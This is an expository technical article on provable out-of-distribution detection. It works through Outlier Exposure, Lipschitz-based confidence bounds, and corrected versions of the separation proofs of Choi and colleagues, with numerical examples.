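# Provable out-of-distribution detection from smooth classifiers and nearby training inputs

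## What is to be guaranteed, and what must be known to guarantee it

A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs such as photographs or medical scans into a fixed list of classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of those classes. Designers normally assume that every input will belong to one of them, which is called the closed-world assumption, but this often fails in use. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the examples of a diagnostic system faced with a disease outside its list, where a confident label means a misdiagnosis, and a self-driving car in a scene unlike its training data, where the safe course is to hand control to a human.

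A known, or in-distribution, input comes from the distribution that the classifier learned to label, and an unknown input belongs to none of its classes. Most work on telling the two apart is experimental. Researchers run a detector on unknown inputs that they kept out of training and count its mistakes. A guarantee is stronger than such a test because it is a proof that the classifier's confidence stays below a stated level even on unknown inputs that nobody has tested. Such proofs exist only under certain conditions, and most of the difficulty lies in meeting those conditions.

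### From class scores to a detector

Ordinary training does not prepare a classifier for unknown inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that separates cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an airplane. Training rewarded only the features that help tell cats from dogs. If the airplane shares some features typical of dogs, the network may label it a dog with high confidence, although it looks like neither animal.

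The last step of the computation makes this worse. For an input x the network produces one score zₖ for each of its C classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax probabilities are positive and sum to 1 over the listed classes, so no probability is left for "something else". They also depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of about 0.94. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 give it the same probability, even though every class now has a low score.

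The confidence at x is the largest of these probabilities, conf(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x), which many papers call the maximum softmax probability. Its lowest possible value is 1/C, when all C classes are equally probable. With ten classes, this minimum is 0.10.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used a classifier's confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, so confidence is a poor estimate of the chance that a label is right. But real digits tended to get even higher confidence, and a detector only needs familiar inputs to score higher than unfamiliar ones. It accepts inputs whose confidence is above a chosen threshold and flags the rest as unknown. Researchers have since proposed many other scores, but *One Model, Many Behaviors*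 (2026), which compares 21 detection methods, still describes a detector as a score plus a threshold.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives the following confidences to 20 known and 20 unknown inputs.

| Confidence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known inputs | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Unknown inputs | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

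AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random known input gets higher confidence than a random unknown one. With 20 inputs of each kind, there are 400 pairs. The 14 known inputs at 0.9 have higher confidence than all 20 unknown inputs, and the other six have higher confidence than 18 each. The known input therefore has higher confidence in 14 × 20 + 6 × 18 = 388 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 97%, compared with 50% for guessing.

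FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures the error at one strict threshold, and papers differ on which group counts as positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats the unknown inputs as positive. The detector must then flag 19 of the 20 unknown inputs in the table, so it flags everything scoring 0.6 or below. This also flags six of the 20 known inputs, giving an FPR95 of 30%. Li and colleagues treat the known inputs as positive. The detector must then accept 19 of the 20 known inputs, so it accepts everything scoring 0.5 or above. This also accepts two of the unknown inputs, giving an FPR95 of 10% for the same detector and data. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

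Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with known inputs as the positive group. FPR95 averaged over 60% for confidence and related scores, so most unknown images passed as known. They also found that a better threshold would not fix this, because confidence mixes doubt about which label is right with doubt about whether any label is right. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and the network is rightly unsure which label to give. AUROC between these photographs and a set of unknown images was only about 60%.

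### Training with outliers

If ordinary training gives the network no reason to be unsure about unknown inputs, one can supply the reason. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich did so with a method they named Outlier Exposure. Alongside the labelled data they collected a large set of other inputs, the training outliers, and trained the network to be uncertain on them. The quantity to minimise is

average of −log p_y(x) over known inputs x with label y
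+ λ × average of −(1/C) Σₖ log pₖ(x′) over outliers x′

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when the correct label gets a high probability. The second is the cross-entropy between the prediction and the uniform distribution, which reaches its minimum, log C, exactly when every class gets probability 1/C. With ten classes that minimum is 2.30. If the network gives an outlier probability 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others, the second term is 4.15, so training moves the prediction towards uniform. The weight λ sets how strongly it does so, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images.

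In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) study the same loss, with the same weight, in a more general setting. They call the approach confidence minimization. Training lowers confidence on a set of unlabelled inputs (the uncertainty set) that may include both known and unknown ones.

With this method, Hendrycks and colleagues cut FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5% and raised AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. These figures are averages over several collections of unknown images not used in training. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) still uses the loss, applying it to plant disease classification.

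*MARVEL* (2026) accurately describes Outlier Exposure as relying on an expectation that low confidence on one set of outliers will generalise to others. However, when Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers, detection improved on most of their collections of unfamiliar classes but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look so unlike the natural images in the usual benchmarks. A proof needs some property of the network that relates its outputs at different inputs.

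### Distance and smoothness

Smoothness is such a property, and defining it requires a distance between inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting one image from another, number by number, gives a list of differences. The Euclidean norm of this list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value among its entries.

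The maximum-norm and Euclidean distances between two images can differ widely. If each of an image's 3072 numbers changes by 0.01, the maximum-norm distance is 0.01, but the Euclidean distance is 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55. If only one number changes, by 0.5, both distances are 0.5. A radius is therefore meaningful only when its norm is specified.

A function g is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number K such that, for every pair of inputs,

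|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K · d(x, x′)

where d is the chosen distance. K is a Lipschitz constant of g. The smallest K that works is the best one to have, but any larger number is also valid.

Suppose a two-class classifier takes a single number x and gives its first class probability 1/(1 + exp(−4x)). The curve is steepest at x = 0, where its slope is 1, so K = 1. Between x = 0 and x = 0.1 the probability rises from 0.50 to just under 0.60, within the rise of 0.10 that K = 1 allows. Replacing the 4 with 40 increases the steepest slope to 10, and the same step then takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.98. Both classifiers assign every input the same label, but only the first is smooth enough for its probability at 0 to be a good estimate of its probability at 0.1.

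### The core inequality

Choi and colleagues assume that no class probability changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. It follows that

conf(x′) ≤ conf(x) + K · d(x, x′)

The class with the largest probability at x′ has probability at most conf(x) at x, and its probability can rise by at most K · d(x, x′) between x and x′. So conf(x′) is at most conf(x) + K · d(x, x′). Swapping x and x′ gives a lower bound, which means that confidence near a known training input cannot drop too fast. The separation theorem of Choi and colleagues combines the two bounds.

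Suppose a ten-class network has confidence 0.12 at a training outlier, K is 2, and a new input lies at distance 0.1 from that outlier. The network's confidence at the new input is at most 0.12 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.32, so a detector that flags inputs with confidence below 0.5 is certain to flag it, whatever it shows. This guarantee holds for distances below 0.19. At 0.44 the bound reaches 1 and becomes useless, since no probability exceeds 1. If K were 20, the bound would already be useless at distance 0.1.

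Using the inequality requires the three numbers on its right-hand side. Confidence at the training outliers is easy to get by running the network on each of them. The training loss is not enough, because it is an average and can be low even when a few outliers have high confidence. K is harder to get, because it has to hold for every pair of inputs. Sampling a million pairs and taking the steepest change shows only that K is at least that large, so a valid K has to come from a proof about the network. K must also match the norm used to measure distance. A network with K = 2 for Euclidean distance on 32 by 32 colour images could need a constant as large as 2 × √3072, about 111, for the maximum norm.

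The distance is easy to compute once a test input arrives. A guarantee made before then requires an argument that future unknown inputs will fall close to the outliers already available, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only inputs that the uncertainty set represents. Each outlier gives a valid bound, so one can use the lowest. The lowest bound need not come from the nearest outlier. For example, an outlier at distance 0.05 with confidence 0.30 gives a bound of 0.40, which is worse than the 0.32 above.

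A low bound alone does not make a good detector, however. A network that gives every class probability 1/C on every input has K = 0 and satisfies the inequality, but its confidence cannot separate known inputs from outliers. The inequality also applies to every input near a training outlier, so a known input there gets low confidence and the detector wrongly flags it. The guarantee is useful only if confidence on known inputs is high enough to leave a gap above the bound.

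### Guarantees in advance and certificates around a given input

At the end of training, we can use K and the confidences at the outliers to compute an upper bound on the confidence at every input within distance r of a given outlier, including inputs not yet seen. We can tell whether the bound applies to a test input from its distance to the outlier, without first determining whether the input is known or unknown.

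Much of the literature on provable robustness instead certifies one input at a time. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give the standard definition for ordinary classification. A certificate at x with radius r is a proof that the predicted label is the same for every input within distance r of x. A certification method may fail to certify an input whose label is stable within that distance, but it must never certify one whose label can change. For OOD detection, the certificate must prove an upper bound on confidence for every input within that distance.

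Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, computed such ceilings with interval bounds, which track the range of values each layer of a network can take. In one example, they gave a CIFAR-10 network a photograph of a chimpanzee, for which it has no class. They proved that its confidence stays below 22.7% for every image within maximum-norm distance 0.01 of the photograph. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%. A network trained with Outlier Exposure alone also had low confidence on the photograph, but when they searched within the same distance for the image with the highest confidence, they found one on which that network was overconfident.

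This is a strong result about one photograph. It is evidence of detection only if someone already knows that the photograph shows something outside the classes, which is what the detector has to determine in deployment. The ball also doesn't contain other photographs of chimpanzees, which would differ from this one by far more than 0.01 in many pixels. Certificates of this kind are best suited to testing, where the researcher knows which inputs are outside the classes and wants to learn how badly small alterations could mislead the detector. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) contains both kinds of guarantee: a bound on confidence in a ball around a given input, and a proof, stated in advance, that confidence is low everywhere far enough from the training data.

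Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish local robustness, which concerns one input and its surroundings, from global robustness, which concerns all pairs of inputs and is the goal of Lipschitz methods. Global robustness of labels cannot hold for every pair, because two inputs on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close and still get different labels. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) therefore restricts the claim to inputs above a set confidence level. The core inequality needs no such restriction, because confidence itself can change gradually across a boundary. However, a global guarantee requires K to allow for the steepest place anywhere in the input space. Cullen and colleagues also note that Lipschitz methods often certify smaller radii than randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over many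 noisy copies of the input.

Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee. Instead of proving a result for each input, they limit how often, on average over future inputs, their procedure approves a prediction that an alteration has flipped. Certifying an image then takes one run of the network instead of 1,950. To set the limit, they need a sample from the distribution that future inputs follow before any alteration. Such a sample is usually available for known inputs but often not for unknown ones. A guarantee based on distance to the training outliers does not require one.

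## Proving that low training loss separates known from unknown inputs

The confidence gap, Δ, is the lowest confidence on any known training input minus the highest confidence on any training outlier. When Δ is positive, a threshold between those two values separates all the known training inputs from the outliers. Choi and colleagues prove in their appendix that a network trained to a low enough loss must have a positive gap. Their Proposition A.1 gives the prediction that minimises the loss at each input, and Lemma A.3 shows that if the total loss is close to its minimum, every prediction is close to the best one. The argument works, but they omit some weights partway through, so the constants below differ from theirs.

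### The best prediction at each input

Suppose the network's prediction at one input does not constrain its predictions at other inputs. The loss can then be minimised separately at each input.

Take a known input, and let tₖ be the true probability that its label is k. For a photograph that certainly shows a cat, t is 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class. The labelled part of the loss contributes −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ. If the same photograph is also in the uncertainty set, it contributes a second term, which is lowest when the prediction is uniform. Let w be the weight of the second term relative to the first. Together they come to

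−Σₖ tₖ log pₖ − (w/C) Σₖ log pₖ = −Σₖ (tₖ + w/C) log pₖ

The numbers tₖ + w/C add up to 1 + w, so dividing them by 1 + w gives a probability distribution:

qₖ = (tₖ + w/C) / (1 + w)

The sum above is (1 + w) times the cross-entropy −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ. By Gibbs' inequality, this cross-entropy reaches its minimum only at p = q, so q is the best prediction at a known input. A training outlier has no label and contributes only the second term, so its best prediction is 1/C for every class.

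Choi and colleagues take w to be λ, the weight of the whole uncertainty term, which gives (tₖ + λ/C)/(1 + λ). With ten classes, λ = 0.5 and a label that is certain, the optimal confidence is (1 + 0.05)/1.5 = 0.70 on a known input and 0.10 on an outlier.

That weight does not fit the paper's own set-up. The uncertainty set has 2n members, half of which are the n labelled inputs repeated. The loss averages its first term over the n labelled inputs and its second over the 2n members of the uncertainty set, so a known input has weight 1/n in the first average and λ/(2n) in the second. This makes w equal to λ/2. The best confidence on a known input becomes (1 + 0.025)/1.25 = 0.82, and the gap between the best predictions is 0.72 instead of 0.60. The published formula would be nearly right if repeated known inputs made up almost all of the uncertainty set.

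A more general theorem in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) confirms the correction. It gives the best prediction for the same loss, using probability distributions in place of finite sets. That prediction is a mixture of the true label probabilities, with weight r, and the uniform distribution, with weight 1 − r. The weight r is the probability that the input came from the labelled data rather than from the data on which training lowers confidence, with λ setting the proportions of the two. A known input here has weight 1 in the labelled data and 0.25 in the other, so r = 1/1.25 = 0.8. The best prediction therefore gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, as before.

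The best prediction ranks the classes in the same order as the true probabilities, so the predicted label does not change. But the ideal network is underconfident, with a confidence of 0.82 for a photograph whose label is beyond doubt.

### From excess loss to a bound on every input

No real network reaches the minimum exactly, so the next step is to work out how far a prediction can stray when the loss is slightly too high. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

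KL(q‖p) = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ)

which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The cross-entropy between q and p equals KL(q‖p) plus a quantity that depends only on q. Training cannot change that quantity, so it cancels when we subtract the lowest possible loss from the actual loss. Writing u for the uniform distribution, the excess is

(1/n) × [(1 + λ/2) × sum of KL(q‖p) over known inputs + (λ/2) × sum of KL(u‖p) over outliers]

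None of these terms can be negative. If the whole excess is at most ε, then each term alone is at most ε, which gives

KL(q‖p) ≤ nε/(1 + λ/2) at every known input
KL(u‖p) ≤ 2nε/λ at every training outlier

Choi and colleagues drop the weights at this step, and their proof uses a number N that they never define. The missing factor n is by far the most important omission. Since the loss is an average, the loss on a single input can be up to n times that average.

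A bound on divergence is not yet a bound on confidence. Pinsker's inequality supplies the link. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of outcomes. Pinsker's inequality limits it:

TV(q, p) ≤ √(KL(q‖p)/2)

A single class is also a set of outcomes, so the probability of any class differs between q and p by at most the right-hand side.

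*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives a short proof, only part of which is needed here. Merging the classes into two outcomes, class k and everything else, never increases the divergence. If class k has probability a under q and b under p, the divergence after merging is the integral of (a − x)/(x(1 − x)) from x = b to x = a. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, the integral is at least 4 × (a − b)²/2 = 2(a − b)². Rearranging gives |a − b| ≤ √(KL/2).

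For example, suppose a network assigns probability 0.30 to one class for an outlier and splits the rest equally among the other nine. The divergence from uniform is 0.116, so by Pinsker's inequality the largest probability can differ from the uniform value of 0.10 by at most 0.24. The actual difference is 0.20.

Canonne shows that the constant 1/√2 in Pinsker's inequality cannot be made smaller in general, and that the inequality is useless once the divergence exceeds 2, because the bound is then above 1. He recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound √(1 − e^(−KL)), which always stays below 1. It does not help here, because it is tighter than Pinsker's inequality only at divergences above about 1.6, where both bounds already allow differences of almost 0.9, more than the entire gap of 0.72 to be protected.

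With C = 10, λ = 0.5 and certain labels, the corrected constants are as follows.

| | Known training input | Training outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the loss | 1.25/n | 0.25/n |
| Best confidence | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Largest divergence from the best prediction | 0.8nε | 4nε |
| Largest error in any class probability | √(0.4nε) | √(2nε) |

The lowest confidence on a known input is at least 0.82 − √(0.4nε), and the highest on an outlier is at most 0.10 + √(2nε). Subtracting,

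Δ ≥ 0.72 − (√0.4 + √2) × √(nε) ≈ 0.72 − 2.047 × √(nε)

The gap is therefore positive whenever nε is below (0.72/2.047)², or about 0.124. At that limit the two confidence bounds meet at about 0.60. So the conclusion of Lemma A.3 still holds after the correction, and the network must separate the two groups once the excess loss is low enough. The limit is much lower than the lemma implies without its weights.

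### The price of controlling every input through an average

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images, so the condition nε < 0.124 becomes ε < 0.0000025. The lowest possible loss in this example is about 1.66, since even perfect predictions leave some cross-entropy. Training would have to bring the loss within 1.5 parts in a million of that value, and somebody would have to compute the loss precisely enough to confirm it.

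Tuning λ barely helps. A larger λ puts more weight on the outliers and so controls them more tightly, but it also lowers the best confidence on known inputs. The best compromise, λ ≈ 1.24, raises the limit from 2.5 to 2.9 millionths.

The limit is somewhat pessimistic because it lets the worst known input and the worst outlier each use the entire excess, when they have to share it. Accounting for this gives nε < 0.216, or ε < 4.3 millionths for n = 50,000. A direct construction shows that little further improvement is possible. Suppose a network makes the best prediction on every training input except one known image and one outlier, and gives both of these a confidence of 0.70, with the remainder spread evenly over the other nine classes. The known image adds 0.047/n to the loss and the outlier adds 0.199/n. The total is 4.9 millionths, and the gap between the two confidences is zero. Replacing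 Pinsker's inequality with a sharper one would therefore gain at most a factor of two.

A low average loss limits the number of failures. In the example, a known input with confidence below 0.60, or an outlier with confidence above 0.60, adds at least about 0.124/n to the loss. An excess of 0.01 therefore allows at most 0.01 × 50,000/0.124, or roughly 4,000, such inputs among the 100,000. This limit of about 4% does not depend on n. An excess of 0.01 is also a far more realistic target than 2.5 millionths.

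Newer theory on unlabelled mixtures also gives guarantees of this weaker kind. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) covers a method that scores each unlabelled input by its gradient, the direction in which that input would push the network's parameters during training, and treats inputs scoring above a threshold as unknown. Its Theorem 8.1 bounds the share of unknown inputs that the filter mistakes for known ones and the share of known inputs that it mistakes for unknown. *Medix* (2025) gives similar bounds for a filter based on the median gradient. The bound on missed outliers falls exponentially as the average gradients of the two groups move apart, but part of it grows as 1/π², where π is the share of outliers in the mixture, so the guarantee is weaker when outliers are rare. Neither result rules out that a particular outlier gets through, so neither can establish the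 low confidence at that outlier that a proof about its neighbourhood needs.

Another way to remove the factor n is to minimize the largest training loss instead of the average. If the divergence from the best prediction is below 0.259 at every training input, Pinsker's inequality keeps every error below 0.36, so two errors total less than the gap of 0.72, regardless of the training set's size. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) compares the two objectives for ordinary classification. One reason it gives for preferring the average is that a lower maximal loss on the training set may not carry over to unseen examples. This matters less here because the guarantee needs the gap at the training inputs themselves and relies on smoothness to extend it to other inputs. The paper also describes situations where the maximal loss is the better objective, such as data with rare but important cases,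 where a few examples can greatly change a classifier's performance.

### Measuring the gap instead of deriving it

A much easier way to establish that a trained network has a gap is to run it on every known training input and every training outlier, then compute the gap from the confidences. With 50,000 inputs in each group, this takes 100,000 runs, which is little computation compared with training, where the network processes every input many times. The result is the exact Δ for those inputs, regardless of how the network came to have the gap, and computing it does not require the lowest possible loss, ε or Pinsker's inequality. The network must be run in the form in which it will be used, without the random cropping of images or random switching-off of units used in training, because these would give the confidences of a different function.

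The measured gap will often be negative. The example detector in the previous section had an AUROC of 97%, but its lowest confidence on a known input was 0.3 and its highest on an unknown one was 0.8. If those were its training inputs, Δ would be −0.5. Requiring a positive gap is stricter than requiring a high score on the usual metrics, because a single outlier among thousands of inputs can make Δ negative.

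When the gap is negative, a guarantee may still hold for some of the training inputs, because it applies to the region around each one separately. In that example, leaving out the two worst outliers, which had confidences of 0.6 and 0.8, raises the gap for the other 18 to 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, but nothing is then guaranteed near the two omitted outliers. One can also leave out the lowest-scoring known inputs, but the detector may then flag them and others like them.

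Once the gap has been measured, the lemma adds little to the guarantee. It still helps explain why confidence minimization tends to produce a gap, and the formula for the best predictions can be used to check whether the network is near the minimum of its loss. For example, if known inputs in a half-known uncertainty set have an average confidence of 0.95 with λ = 0.5, the network is not near that minimum, whatever the training curve looks like.

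### What the proof assumes

The figure of 0.82 holds only when each known input has just one possible label. If the most probable label of a known input has true probability t, the best confidence exceeds 1/C by (t − 1/C)/(1 + λ/2). For a photograph that is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, the best confidence falls to 0.42, and the gap between it and 1/C falls to 0.32. If all classes are equally likely, the gap is zero.

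Bitterwolf and colleagues construct a case where this happens. A classifier must identify the country that issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. The national side identifies the country, but the other side is the same for every country, so the best prediction there is uniform. The training outliers are photographs of poker chips, for which the best prediction is also uniform. At the minimum of the loss, half of the coin photographs therefore get exactly the same confidence as the poker chips, even though coins and chips are easy to tell apart, and further training would not help. A network with an additional class for outliers would separate them easily, because it can give that class a low probability while spreading the rest evenly over the countries. In experiments with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, the two approaches performed about equally well when trained in the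 same way, so the flaw seems to matter little when most labels are clear.

If a photograph appears once in the training data, the loss contains only its recorded label, so the best confidence is 0.82 whether or not that label is correct. Confidence therefore separates even a mislabeled photograph from the outliers, although the classification is wrong. Problems arise when identical or nearly identical inputs have conflicting labels, as with the shared side of the coins.

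The proof also assumes that the network can reach the best prediction at every input at once. Softmax can produce each prediction individually. For example, a confidence of 0.82 with 0.02 for each other class requires the top score to exceed the others by log 41, or about 3.7. But all the predictions come from one set of parameters, and a small or smooth enough network may be unable to give 0.82 to one image and 0.10 to a very similar one. In that case the lemma is still true, but its condition is never met because the excess loss never falls below the limit. Measuring the excess against the best network of the same design, instead of the pointwise minimum, would make it look smaller but would break the proof, because the individual terms that must be non-negative could then be negative.

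The most awkward assumption is that every known input in the uncertainty set is also in the labelled set. Choi and colleagues define the unknown inputs as those that remain in the test set after removing everything in the training set. Under that definition, a program could find the unknown inputs without error, and without training a neural network, by checking which unlabelled inputs are missing from the labelled set.

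The proof fails without the assumption. A known input that is in the uncertainty set but not in the labelled set contributes only the uncertainty term to the loss, so its best prediction is uniform, as for an outlier. In practice a network may predict more confidently on such an input than on an outlier. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) uses this in a related method that stops training early, before the network fits these known inputs. But this effect depends on how training proceeds, and a low final loss is not evidence that it happened. Measuring the gap involves the same difficulty, because finding the highest confidence among the outliers requires knowing which unlabelled inputs are outliers.

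A set that contains only outliers avoids both problems. Known inputs then contribute only the labelled term to the loss, so their best confidence rises to 1 and the gap between the best predictions rises to 0.90. With 50,000 outliers and λ = 0.5, the same calculation as before allows an excess loss of 5.6 millionths, a limit still too strict to be practical. The gap is now easy to measure, however, because the status of every input is known. The drawback is that someone has to collect and check the outliers, which is the work a mixed uncertainty set was meant to avoid.

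One weakness of the lookup program is that it would report a new photograph of a cat as unknown if a single pixel differed from the stored copy. A smooth network avoids this because it must give the two photographs nearly the same confidence.

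## Extending the separation to unseen inputs nearby

A positive gap at the training inputs covers only finitely many inputs. Choi and colleagues extend it to nearby unseen inputs in Proposition A.4 of their appendix. The proposition assumes a given Lipschitz constant K and an uncertainty set whose known members all repeat labelled inputs. There are then positive numbers ε and δ such that, if training brings the loss within ε of its minimum, every input within δ of a known training input gets higher confidence than every input within δ of a training outlier.

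### The proof and its radius

A low enough loss gives a positive gap Δ, as the previous section showed. Let m be the lowest confidence on any known training input and M the highest on any outlier, so that Δ = m − M. By the core inequality,

conf(x′) ≥ m − Kδ if x′ is within δ of a known training input
conf(x′) ≤ M + Kδ if x′ is within δ of a training outlier

The lower bound exceeds the upper bound when 2Kδ < Δ, so the covered radius can be any δ satisfying

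δ < Δ/(2K)

A threshold halfway between m and M then puts both neighbourhoods on the right side.

Suppose m = 0.75, M = 0.15 and K = 2. The gap is 0.6, so δ must be below 0.15, and the halfway threshold is 0.45. Confidence is at least 0.75 − 0.28 = 0.47 at distance 0.14 from a known training input, and at most 0.15 + 0.28 = 0.43 at the same distance from an outlier. With the ideal gap of 0.72 from the previous section, the radius would be just under 0.36/K.

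The threshold t can be anywhere between M and m, not just halfway. It covers a radius of (t − M)/K around the outliers and (m − t)/K around the known inputs, and the two radii always add up to Δ/K. Raising the threshold in the example from 0.45 to 0.65 widens the radius around outliers from 0.15 to 0.25 and shrinks the radius around known inputs to 0.05. This may be worth doing if missing an unknown input is much worse than raising a false alarm.

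Under Proposition A.4, some positive δ exists, but there may be no test input within δ of a training input. With K = 10,000 and a gap of 0.6, the proposition still holds, but δ is below 0.00003.

Some δ exists whenever confidence is continuous, even without a Lipschitz constant. Each training input then has a neighbourhood in which confidence changes by less than Δ/2. There are finitely many training inputs, so one of these neighbourhoods is the smallest, and its radius works for all of them. Knowing K gives a numerical value for δ, which one can compare with the distances to real test inputs.

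The "right side" also depends entirely on which training input is nearby, so the theorem guarantees a correct decision only when the test input is of the same kind as that training input. Suppose a network sorts scans into healthy and several known diseases, and a new scan differs from a stored healthy one only in a faint spot of 3 by 3 pixels, each darker by 0.04. The spot is a sign of a disease outside the list, so the detector should reject the scan. But the Euclidean distance between the two scans is √9 × 0.04 = 0.12, which is within the covered radius of 0.15. Confidence on the new scan is therefore at least 0.75 − 0.24 = 0.51, and the detector is certain to accept it.

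### A separate radius for each training input

Using one radius everywhere is wasteful, because it lets the worst known input and the worst outlier set the limit for all the others. Fix a threshold t instead, and look at one outlier with confidence s. The core inequality keeps confidence below t at every distance below

(t − s)/K

Around a known training input with confidence c, the corresponding radius is (c − t)/K. Neither formula depends on any other training input, so if a known input scores lower than an outlier, the radii around the other training inputs are unaffected.

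The example detector from the first section has a gap of −0.5, so no common radius exists. If its 40 inputs were training inputs, a threshold of 0.45 and K = 2 would give these radii.

| Training inputs | Confidence | Covered radius |
|---|---|---|
| 14 known | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| 5 known | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 1 known | 0.3 | none |
| 18 outliers | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 1 outlier | 0.6 | none |
| 1 outlier | 0.8 | none |

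Leaving out the two worst outliers, as the previous section did, raises the gap to 0.1 and gives a common radius just under 0.025. Separate radii cover five times that distance around the other 18 outliers, but lose the known input at 0.3.

The same arithmetic proves that the detector fails near an outlier that has no radius. Every input within (0.8 − 0.45)/2 = 0.175 of the outlier with confidence 0.8 has confidence above 0.45, so the detector accepts all of them. Making the network smoother without first lowering the confidence at that outlier would only enlarge the region where the detector is guaranteed to be wrong.

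Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive a radius of the same form for a general detection score. Their Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the score changes only within some distance of the training input, so they cap the radius at that distance. A local constant is often much smaller than a global one, so the formula gives a larger radius before the cap is applied.

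To enlarge the radius, Sharifi and colleagues penalize the gradient of the score, which is its rate of change at a single point. They apply the penalty only to training inputs whose score is already good enough, so it does not spread mistakes to nearby inputs. Adding it to Outlier Exposure lowered FPR95 from 21.8% to 18.8% for one CIFAR-10 network, with known inputs as the positive group. This is some evidence that smoothing around training inputs helps detection, but it does not show that the test images were inside a certified radius. The method uses the gradient as a stand-in for the Lipschitz constant, and the gradient at a point does not limit how steep the score becomes a short distance away.

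Could a cleverer argument get larger regions out of the same numbers? For a single score with a global constant K, the answer is no. von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, use a classical construction that extends a function from finitely many points to the whole space. Given a score f at training inputs xᵢ, the largest and smallest extensions with constant K are

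upper(x) = minᵢ [f(xᵢ) + K · d(x, xᵢ)]
lower(x) = maxᵢ [f(xᵢ) − K · d(x, xᵢ)]

The functions upper and lower both have Lipschitz constant at most K and agree with f at every training input, provided that K is a valid Lipschitz constant for f on those inputs. So if upper(x) is above the threshold and lower(x) is below it, one admissible function accepts x and the other flags it. Determining whether f itself accepts x then requires knowing more about the network than K and its confidences on the training inputs.

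### Why the common radius never exceeds half the distance between the groups

Under the formula Δ/(2K), a wider gap covers more unseen inputs, but only up to a limit set by the distances in the training data. Choi and colleagues do not derive this limit, but the derivation takes only a few lines.

Let D be the smallest distance between any known training input and any training outlier. At the closest pair, confidence differs by at least Δ, and it can differ by at most K · D. Therefore

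K ≥ Δ/D

Substituting this into the radius gives

δ < Δ/(2K) ≤ D/2

A wider gap forces the network to be steeper somewhere, which cancels the gap's effect on the common radius. If the closest known input and outlier are 0.5 apart, the common radius stays below 0.25 for any gap and any network.

The inequality also makes it easy to check a claimed K. With a gap of 0.6 and K = 2, no known training input can be closer than 0.3 to an outlier. If a search finds a pair 0.2 apart, K must be at least 3, so the claimed value is wrong or applies to a different norm. If an image appears in both groups, D is zero and no positive gap is possible.

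von Luxburg and Bousquet proved the same bound for ordinary two-class problems. Their function must be at least 1 on one class and at most −1 on the other, so the gap is 2, and their Lemma 11 gives a Lipschitz constant of at least 2/D. Their next lemma shows that some function attains it. Rescaled to a threshold t and a gap Δ, that function is

g(x) = t + (Δ/2D) × [distance to nearest outlier − distance to nearest known input]

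At a known training input, the second distance is zero and the first is at least D, so g is at least t + Δ/2. At an outlier, g is at most t − Δ/2. Moving x changes each of the two distances by no more than the distance moved, so the Lipschitz constant of g is at most Δ/D. The half-distance limit is therefore the best possible for a score computed in this way, though a neural network may not come close to it.

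*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) derives the same distance, half the separation between classes, for classifiers with several labels. If the classes are at least 2r apart, it constructs a classifier that labels every input correctly and keeps that label within radius r of the input. The classifier's score for each class is the input's distance to that class divided by r. The theorem uses distances to the full set of inputs each class could produce, but a designer has only a finite sample. An unseen member of one class may be much closer to another class than any training example is.

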